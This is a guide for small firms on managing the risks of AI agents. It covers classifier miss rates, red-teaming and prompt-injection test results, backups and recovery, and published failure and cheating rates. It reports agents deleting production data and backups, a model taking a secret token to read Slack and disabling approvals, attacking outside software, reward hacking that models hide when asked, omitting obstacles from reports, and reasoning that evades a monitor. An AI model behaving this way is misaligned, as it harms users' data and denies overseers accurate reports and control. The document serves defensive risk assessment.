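In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. Users can probably prevent some of these misses by stating limits in the request, such as "don't delete anything on the server", because the classifier receives the user's words. But the classifier can still misinterpret those limits, so permissions that block deletion are more reliable.

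Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

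The fall from 12% to 7% is a real improvement against Apollo's attacks, although the combined figure includes some attacks that Anthropic had used to make the changes. The earlier 17% is the share of real overeager actions that the classifier missed, where the hard part was deciding what the user had agreed to. Apollo's attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, so the later result doesn't show that the 17% has fallen, and Anthropic warns against using the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work. The 11% in the tester study comes from another set of commands. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of artificial overeager actions, but the tests were different, so this doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier.

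In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, though they don't consider the two figures directly comparable. Ambiguity matters for small firms because requests such as "tidy up the old files" are common in ordinary office work. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a classifier that judges only the text of a command can also miss harm hidden in the script that the command runs.

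### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with those that used auto mode. It looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, as deleting rows from a live database would. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

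The main problem is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode had the same number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in 60 sessions of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Auto mode would look much safer, although serious harm was equally common in both. Anthropic doesn't say how often its systems flag each kind of session.

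Users also choose their mode, and some switch to manual for their riskiest work, as one of Anthropic's customer stories shows. This can lead to more serious accidents in manual sessions even if manual review helps. Many "manual" sessions also include standing approvals, so the user may never have been asked about the harmful action. The comparison is therefore evidence that manual mode, as people use it, often fails to prevent harm. It doesn't measure how much harm careful review prevents, and a firm can't use the 2.4% as its own risk per session.

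All these figures come from Claude Code. When an office manager uses Cowork in Auto mode, a classifier tested on shell commands may not be as good at judging whether an email should go to a particular customer.

### Where a person's review is worth the time

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical setups for the same coding agent, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second has more oversight but a worse outcome, because the reviewer gets tired and starts approving everything. A small firm should therefore reserve approvals for a few decisions that someone has time to think about.

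The agent's plan is a good place to start reviewing, because it comes before any damage and describes the work in ordinary language. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally can't edit the project's files until the user approves the plan. The user can check which systems and folders the agent intends to change, what it will delete, and how to undo the work if it goes wrong. After approving the plan, the user can let the agent start in auto mode or approve each edit by hand.

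A plan can't reveal a problem that the agent hasn't noticed. In the September deletion of 48,218 files, "delete the old copy and make a new one" would have sounded sensible to anyone who didn't know about the links into the live project. An agent can also depart from its plan when something fails, as PocketOS's agent did.

Irreversible steps should need separate approval, even after someone has approved the plan. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that Claude Code applies a user's "deny" and explicit "ask" rules before the classifier. A firm can therefore let the classifier handle routine commands but require approval before the agent deletes stored data. Spending money and contacting customers also warrant an "ask" rule, if the firm lets the agent do them at all. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that when Codex controls the screen, requests to use an application still go to the user.

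*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some Anthropic customers who don't rely on auto mode for messages to other people. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to others. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it sends them. These examples are more telling because they appear in marketing for auto mode.

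A person should also review changes to production systems, such as a live website or customer database. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on these systems and checks each tool call by hand. Anthropic, too, recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Such changes should be rare enough to review carefully, and a mistake can affect every customer at once.

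An owner who can't read database commands can have the agent try the change on a test copy first and check the result, for example by comparing the number of customers before and after. If the owner can't check the result either, someone who can, such as the contractor who built the system, should approve the change before the agent makes it on the live database.

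## Noticing, stopping and undoing damage

Some dangerous actions will get past the sandbox, the permissions, the classifier and the person who read the plan. The loss then depends on how soon somebody notices and how much the firm can restore. For a small organisation, time spent on recovery often achieves more than time spent on prevention, because recovery reduces the damage whatever the cause. A read-only key prevents one kind of deletion, while a good backup can restore the files whether the agent misread a path, an attacker planted an instruction or a disk failed. The UK's Department for Education lists cyber attacks, accidental deletion, hardware failure, cloud outages and fire among the events that backups help with. Backups also help with risks that nobody has identified, which ISO includes in its definition of residual risk.

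### The lost television season

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, blamed an AI agent. According to a summary of that first report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edit, and many hundreds of days of work were lost. Tom's Hardware and other outlets repeated the story.

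TV4 now says AI had nothing to do with the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, at first said the cause was still unclear but disputed the suggestion that an AI agent had acted independently. TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor" at the production company, Mastiff. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports the same finding.

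Nobody disputes that the edit is gone, that the backup failed and that the raw footage survived. Mastiff has to cut the series again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. Nobody has proven that any agent had access to the server, and Tom's Hardware noted that no one had reported what the agent was supposed to do there. TV4 was investigating its own supplier, but a named broadcaster's finding is still stronger evidence than anonymous sources, so the case should not count as a loss caused by AI. Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem". A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent caused the loss, so the dispute hardly matters for planning backups.

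### What a firm can undo

Backups do nothing for some losses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise classifying an agent's actions by reversibility as well as by impact and likelihood. For a small firm, the classification might look like this:

| Loss | What the firm can get back |
| :- | :- |
| A bad edit to a document | All of it, if an earlier version still exists |
| A deleted database | Everything up to the newest usable backup |
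| A leaked key | Control of the account, but not the data someone has already read with it |
| A payment to the wrong account | Possibly the money, if the bank acts in time |
| A sent email | Nothing, though the firm can send a correction |
| Leaked customer records | Nothing, and the firm may have a duty to report the breach |

Blocked tools and "ask" rules are most valuable for payments, messages and leaks, which are hard to undo. Delaying an irreversible action can also leave time to cancel it. For example, the agent can save an email as a draft, schedule a payment for the next day, or move old files to an archive folder instead of deleting them.

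A reversible loss becomes permanent if nobody notices it in time. A missing client folder is obvious the next morning, but a wrong tax rate in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed until the accountant sees it eleven months later. If the firm keeps only thirty days of backups, every backup will by then contain the error. The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* gives the example of keeping daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year.

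### What undo and version control leave out

Claude Code can rewind edits it makes with its own editing tools, but Anthropic warns that this feature does not track files changed by shell commands. A script deleted the 48,218 files in September, so rewinding would not have restored them. Anthropic says the equivalent feature for developers who build their own agents has further limits: it works only within the session that made the changes, ignores remote and network files, and does not undo creating, moving or deleting folders.

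The computer's own Trash is not a reliable safeguard either, because the command `rm -rf` deletes files without putting them there. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three complaints about one OpenAI model in July 2026. Matt Shumer, an investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac to `rm -rf`. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said the agent ran destructive tests that emptied the tables of a live database. A user named Kudish recovered from backups. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), said that such deletions mostly happened when people gave Codex full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary home folder by changing the setting that names the user's home folder, and deleted the real one by mistake.

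Version control, usually Git, gives programmers a better form of undo. A commit saves a version of the project's files, and a push copies the commits to a remote service such as GitHub. Doing both before each session takes a minute. In the September case, a recent push would have preserved the committed code.

Git holds only what somebody has committed. It doesn't hold uncommitted edits, new files nobody has added, or files it is configured to ignore, which often include local settings and data. It also doesn't hold database contents or cloud account settings, such as which web address leads to which server. Restoring last week's code doesn't undo the agent's changes to the database, and the old code may not work with the altered tables. The database therefore needs its own backup, and the owner should export the cloud settings or at least keep screenshots of them.

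The remote copy is also at risk if the agent's login lets it overwrite the project's history there. GitHub and similar services let the owner forbid this for the main version of the code. Before starting the agent, an office worker without Git can get much of the same protection by copying the working folder somewhere the agent can't reach.

### A backup that no agent credential can delete

PocketOS lost its database and its backups in one request because both were in the same volume. Ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, has long made backups unusable too, by encrypting any backup drives and cloud folders it can reach. An agent signed in as an employee can reach much the same drives and folders, so the advice on ransomware also applies well to agents.

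In the NCSC post *Offline backups in an online world*, James L recommends keeping at least one backup offline at any time. With external drives, that means keeping one unplugged. For cloud backups, he suggests that the computers making them hold valid credentials for the storage only while using it. Where the service allows, those credentials should permit only adding new backups, so that nothing using them can overwrite the old ones. He also cites the common "3-2-1" rule of three copies on two devices, with one off-site, and points out that a firm can follow it and still have every copy connected at once.

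The NCSC goes further and suggests that a backup service should refuse destructive requests from any of a customer's accounts, including the administrator's. The customer would have to authorise an exceptional deletion by a separate route agreed in advance. A weaker option is soft deletion, in which the service hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period. That works only if somebody notices the deletion before the period ends.

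A five-person firm could meet most of this with two external drives, swapped every week so that one is always disconnected, and a cloud backup whose password is not saved on any computer the agent uses. If the backup is encrypted, the owner needs a copy of the key on paper, because the backup can't be read if the agent wipes the laptop holding the only key. A synchronised folder such as Dropbox is not enough by itself, because it copies deletions to every computer and an agent signed in to the account may be able to delete the older versions too.

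Backups also stop working without anyone noticing. The NCSC recommends alerts when backups stop, when somebody requests a mass deletion or when the retention period changes. It considers an automated email to a monitored group mailbox sufficient for a smaller organisation.

### Backup age and restore time

How well a firm can recover depends on the age of its newest usable backup, which determines how much work it loses, and on how long a restore takes, which determines how long it can't operate normally. Planners set a target for each. The target for backup age is the recovery point objective, which NIST's *RPO* entry defines as "the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage". TechTarget's *RPO vs. RTO* describes it as the most data an organisation can lose, and describes the recovery time objective, the target for restoring, as the longest acceptable downtime.

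Only a full restore shows whether a firm meets its recovery targets. The owner restores everything to a spare computer or a separate folder, so that a faulty backup can't overwrite good data. The owner then opens some files and looks for the most recent order or invoice. The recovery time should run from the decision to restore until staff could work again. That includes finding passwords and downloading the data, which can take longer than the restore.

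Suppose a shop takes ten orders an hour from 8 am to 8 pm, backs up its order database at 2 am and has timed a restore at six hours. An agent deletes the database, somebody notices immediately, and the shop can't take orders until the restore is complete. The number of orders affected depends on when the deletion happens:

| Time of deletion | Orders lost since the backup | Orders missed during the restore | Total |
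| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| 8 am | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 pm | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 5 pm | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 8 pm | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The lost orders are worse than the missed ones, because those customers have paid and the shop no longer knows what they bought. It would have to rebuild the list from payment records and confirmation emails.

Slow detection makes the loss larger. If the agent deletes the database at 11 pm on Monday and nobody notices until 8 am on Tuesday, the 2 am backup has copied an empty database. The newest usable backup, from 2 am on Monday, is by then 30 hours old. The shop loses all 120 of Monday's orders and misses 60 more before the restore ends at 2 pm. If it keeps only one backup, the empty copy has replaced the good one and the shop has nothing to restore.

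Hourly backups would cut the loss to at most ten orders, provided somebody notices quickly, but the restore would still take six hours. If the owner can't accept that delay, the shop needs a standby copy of the database or a way to take orders without it, even if only on paper.

### Records outside the agent's reach

With a record of the agent's tool calls, a firm can work out what to restore and which keys to revoke. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool and API calls. He also suggests watching for failed calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. In a small firm, repeated requests to a website the allowlist blocks would be a good reason to check what the agent has been reading.

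The agent should not be able to change the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

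Small firms already have some suitable records, because many email providers, code hosts and banks keep activity logs that an ordinary account usually can't edit. These logs are much easier to use if the agent has a separate account. The owner should check how long each service keeps them. A session transcript on the agent's own computer has more detail, but it needs to be copied to storage that the agent can't write to. Few people should have access to that storage, because transcripts can contain passwords and customer data.

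### Why an alarm may not go off

Security software on a computer monitors which programs start and which files they open, but it saw Cowork's original virtual machine as a single program and couldn't look inside. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, though Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. Security software on users' computers can't see inside Cowork's newer cloud sessions either. A lack of antivirus alerts is therefore poor evidence that an agent has done nothing wrong.

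A log may look normal too. When a planted instruction makes an agent upload a file, the entry shows the agent's usual account using a valid key to make a permitted request, with no sign that a stranger wanted the upload. Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterwards, so it scans tool results beforehand. That conclusion is slightly too pessimistic if the firm using the agent has also recorded what the agent read, because the planted text will be in that record, though somebody first needs a reason to look there.

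That reason will often come from outside the log, such as a payment missing from the accounts or a customer asking about a strange email. A firm can also set a trap. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff discussed the malicious prompt on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack. They added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up. A shop could similarly add an invented customer to its database, with an email address used for nothing else. Any message to that address would suggest that the list has leaked.

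### Stopping the agent and revoking its keys

A stop button is useful mainly against slow damage. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but an agent emailing customers one by one, or working through the wrong folder file by file, gives an attentive user time to act. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Letting the agent run and interrupting when needed suits people who can tell when the work has gone off course, but it fails when nobody is watching.

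Automatic limits are better for unattended tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting an agent's resource use so that long-running tasks stop. It describes agents that keep replanning and handing work to each other until they strain the system. The owner should set a spending limit on the AI account, on any cloud service the agent can use and on any payment card it can charge. Some services only send a warning when spending passes the limit, so the owner should choose a hard cap or a prepaid balance where available.

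If something goes wrong, the order of the steps matters:

1. Stop the session in the app or web page that controls it, and pause its scheduled tasks. Closing the laptop does not stop a cloud session.
2. Revoke the agent's keys at the services that issued them, disconnect its connectors and sign its accounts out everywhere. With some services, changing the password leaves existing logins working.
3. Save the transcript and the services' logs. Do not ask the agent to repair the damage, because new files can overwrite deleted ones that a specialist might have recovered.
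4. Restore from the backup, and check the result before reconnecting anything.

Revoking the keys comes before restoring the data because anyone or anything that still holds a working key can delete the restored copy. Revoking is easier when the agent's credentials are separate from the user's. Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine to receive a limited token for each session, which can expire or be revoked without affecting the user's own login. The owner should try the first two steps once on a harmless session and keep the instructions on paper, since the agent may have wiped the computer that stores them.

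## Reading published failure rates

How much effort a firm should put into backups and recovery drills depends partly on how often its agent is likely to do harm. AI companies publish figures on this, mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures vary enormously, even for one model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these four for GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | Failure rate |
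| :- | -: |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own attacks, per query | 0.21% |
| Prompt injection, attacks collected by the security startup Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tasks designed to invite mistakes | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in coding tasks taken from OpenAI's staff | 0.063% |

The highest of these published failure rates is about 135 times the lowest. None of them is wrong, but a firm that used one in a risk estimate without knowing where it came from could be off by a factor of 100.

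### What lies behind a rate

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted within a stated number of attempts. Before relying on one, a firm should find out which model and safeguards were tested, what task the agent was doing, how many attempts the attackers had, whether they could adapt their attacks between attempts, and what counted as success.

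The published failure rate is often for a different model from the one a small firm uses. When OpenAI brought GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users in October 2026, paying customers got a cheaper model called GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese report on the card for these two models, gives their scores for resisting injected instructions as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna. Astra scored 99.79% in September. The failure rates are therefore 2.87% for Sol, 4.20% for Luna and 0.21% for Astra. If the test stayed the same between the two cards, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra.

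The task can affect the failure rate even more. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model worked through a graphical screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model, whose card appeared in February 2026, is now several versions old, and newer models resist injection far better. But a failure rate from coding tasks is still a poor guide to the risk of an agent that controls the screen.

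Attackers who can change their wording after a failure are more dangerous than a fixed list of attacks. A fixed list also goes out of date. OpenAI acknowledges that its older models do badly on one such list partly because the attacks were written to beat them. A new model can look good on the same list because the attacks weren't written to beat it. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in its injection test, so the 0.21% result may partly reflect practice against that style of attack.

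Changing what counts as a failure can also change a rate a lot. OpenAI tests how its models react to a barrier such as an "access denied" message. In the September card, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs. In the October figures that 鲍 reports, the same model's rate is 34%. OpenAI had revised some of these tests in between, and 鲍 describes the later figure as successful circumvention, whereas the September figure counted attempts. GPT-6 Sol scored 28% in October, but most of the apparent improvement from 64% came from the change of test.

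### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. The chance that an attack fails is 1 − p, the chance that n attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. A single email that the agent reads can be an attempt, and emails cost almost nothing to send. An attacker can also send the same message to 100,000 firms and expect it to work at about 100 of them, so a rate that seems acceptable to each firm can still make the attack worthwhile.

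Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time within a hundred attempts, which is less than the roughly 10% expected if every attempt had the same chance. The most likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that of 100 test scenarios, 93 never fail and 7 each fail on average once in 70 attempts. The average rate is still 0.1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, attackers would have succeeded in about 5.3% of them.

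Opus 4.7's figures alone don't prove that attempts aren't independent, because rounding could explain the result. A true success rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, and with a 0.06% rate, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed 5.8% of the time. The screen figures for Opus 4.6 are much better evidence. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks would have succeeded within 20 attempts in 98% of cases, but in more than a fifth of cases, all 200 attempts failed.

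So an average rate may not match any small firm's actual risk. In the imaginary test, a firm whose setup resembled one of the 93 scenarios would be safe from those attacks, while a firm whose setup resembled one of the other 7 would have a 76% chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeded. A firm usually can't tell which group it is in. The risk could also be higher than the formula gives, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on later attempts.

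The formula can also convert a failure rate over several attempts into a per-attempt rate. Astra's 8.5% over 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts were independent, and to a higher average if the successes clustered in a few scenarios. Both rates are well over twice the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test, so the extra attempts explain only part of the difference. Gray Swan's attacks must also have been harder for Astra to resist.

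A rate is easy to misread when a summary gives the number of attempts separately. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive coding attacks on Claude Fable 5, with "200 attempts/scenario". If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If attackers succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model was extremely hard to beat. Anyone who wants to use the number has to check the model's card to see which is meant.

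### No successes in 720 attacks

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published a prompt injection test that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In each of 72 scenarios, the agent read content that contained hidden instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

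The true rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.1%, 720 independent attempts would all fail nearly half the time. If it were 1%, they would all fail in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate p for which all n attempts would fail 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the answer is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. With 720 attempts, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

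That calculation treats ten runs of one scenario as ten separate tests. But a model that resists a hidden instruction once will probably resist the same text again, so repeats add much less information than new scenarios would. If the ten runs always came out alike, Trajectory Labs would in effect have run 72 tests, and the upper bound would be 3/72, or about 4%. The 4% bound is more appropriate for a firm worried about an attack that nobody has tried yet, because a new attack is a new scenario.

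Even the 4% rate applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt them to the models it was testing, though a determined attacker would. It also used its own browser connection, so the results don't reflect the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions.

The result Anthropic presents as evidence for auto mode is really evidence that the models themselves resist these attacks. With auto mode off and every permission check bypassed, attacks on the Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 runs. The difference between that and zero successes with auto mode on is too small to show that auto mode made the agents any safer against these attacks.

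The test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Codex had full access, 137 of 720 attacks on Sol succeeded (19.03%). Auto-review clearly helped, reducing that to 42 of 720 (5.83%). Sol also did worse in tasks where it used a browser through screenshots than in those where its tools returned text, so the gap between the two still existed in July 2026. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, notes that OpenAI has since changed Auto-review. OpenAI has also replaced Sol.

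### Finding figures for the current models

By December 2026, a firm choosing an agent would be comparing models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, but the injection figures above are all for earlier models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 on 1 September. New versions come out so often that much of the published evidence will always describe models that customers have stopped using.

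A newer version of a model can be less safe than the previous one in some ways. According to OpenAI's own account, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within what its users and developers want. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which matters to an owner who relies on the agent's closing summary to learn what went wrong. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into giving forbidden help) and had to adjust when it refuses high-risk requests.

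The failure rates in the companies' cards can't be used to rank their models either. OpenAI's 0.21% for Astra and the 0.41% for Fable 5 come from different attackers, tasks and ways of counting, so they don't show that Astra is twice as safe. The comparison is fairer when an outside tester runs the same attacks on every company's models. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that was before Astra appeared.

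Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in December 2026, has a page for each model and includes an injection benchmark. A small firm can look up the exact version it uses, then read the developer's card to see which safeguards were on. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the model that was hardest to break to 11.4% for the easiest, out of 24 models. These competitions don't reproduce any firm's setup, but they test models against people who adapt their attacks and compete for prize money.

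### OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

Injection failure rates leave out mistakes and overeager actions, which need no attacker. To estimate how often these happen in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex. It removed the last step of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. A language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools, so the agent could not damage real systems. A monitoring model then graded the agent's actions from 0 to 4.

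Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 grade 3 flags, or one in about 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Neither received a grade 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. With so few events, Astra's count could easily have been anywhere from about 24 to 48 by chance alone.

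Not every flagged action would have caused a loss. In one case, the user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it gave an hourly helper every available permission and turned off approvals. The helper might have run for years without harm, or it might have caused another incident like the one at PocketOS. Overall, Astra was flagged less often than Sol, but it searched for credentials more often, which is another reason to remove old keys from the places where an agent works.

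Several things could make the true rate higher than one in 1,600. The simulation covered only the last step of each conversation, whereas a long job gives the agent many chances to go wrong. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so some of the apparent improvement may come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags, so suspicion of a test is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

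OpenAI warns against using the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company. Its staff are experienced engineers working on systems with many internal controls, while a small shop may give vaguer instructions and have only one copy of its customer list. The shop can learn from the simulation that serious overreach is uncommon in everyday coding but to be expected over thousands of tasks, though not what share of its own tasks will end in a loss.

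The office test in the same card gives much higher rates because OpenAI designed it to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions and files that are easy to confuse. Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.4% of these tasks, or 3.0% with the default instructions on when to ask for confirmation. Those instructions helped the older Sol far more, cutting its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra took no destructive actions, but the published table doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't apply the rule of three to that zero.

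Clear instructions also made a large difference in a UK AI Security Institute experiment that OpenAI describes in the card. The institute gave Astra very hard simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Few office tasks resemble hacking exercises, but telling an agent what is off limits takes only one sentence. The firm still needs a permission that enforces the limit, because the more explicit instructions did not prevent every attack.

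Collections of incidents can't fill the gap left by these tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving. An AI model labelled 622 of them destructive and 121 severe. The reports help identify what can go wrong but, like Cyera's count of damaging incidents, can't give a rate per task.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

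Gray Swan's tracker also measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with how its work is scored, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or violates a limit it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team still needed, then finished without filing a report.

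These are some of the December 2026 results, which come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| :- | -: |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
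| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can have a large effect. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as an agent that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first agent could cheat constantly at one firm and never at another, depending on how much of each firm's work resembled that one scenario. Small gaps in the table, such as 0.8% versus 1.1%, are therefore no reason to choose one model over another. The gap between 4% and 60% is far too large to come from one odd scenario, and it is a good reason not to give a model near the bottom of the table unsupervised access to anything important.

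The rates are also specific to these tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking exercises in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models through 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that passed. NIST had earlier found it in 0.3% of records from the same benchmark. The two rates aren't directly comparable because NIST's also counts failed runs, but Kouremetis checked every run individually and so may have caught more cheating. A low cheating rate can mean either that the agents rarely cheated or that the auditors checked less thoroughly.

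Kouremetis then added warnings to the instructions. The strictest version listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. A small firm can't repeat an experiment of this size, but it can give a new agent a few harmless jobs where it could take a shortcut, such as clearing space in a folder with one file marked as still in use. The firm can then check the folder itself, since the agent may leave things out of its report.

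### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

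METR was judging the risk of a catastrophe, so a firm can't use the review to estimate how often an agent will delete a client folder. A small firm can still use it to judge how far to trust a vendor's account of its own safety. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the only one customers see, led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

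METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A firm should have similar doubts about any low figure from a test that has never been shown to catch the problem it is meant to detect. METR agreed mostly because of the July models' limits, so its agreement is less reassuring about the stronger models Anthropic has released since.

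## Estimating the remaining risk for a small firm

A small firm can estimate its remaining risk by combining published failure rates, which don't describe any particular firm, with facts about itself, such as how many tasks its agents run and how large a loss it could withstand. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but most of the inputs are guesses, so the firm also needs to know how much the estimate would change if a guess were wrong.

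### Eight developers and 15,360 tasks

Consider an invented software company with eight developers, no security staff and £150,000 in reserves. An action classifier checks what its coding agents do. Every input in this table is an assumption:

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent tasks | 8 developers × 40 a week × 48 weeks = 15,360 a year | Invented |
| Tasks in which the agent attempts something damaging | 1 in 2,000 | Invented, but close to the 1 in 1,600 in OpenAI's simulation |
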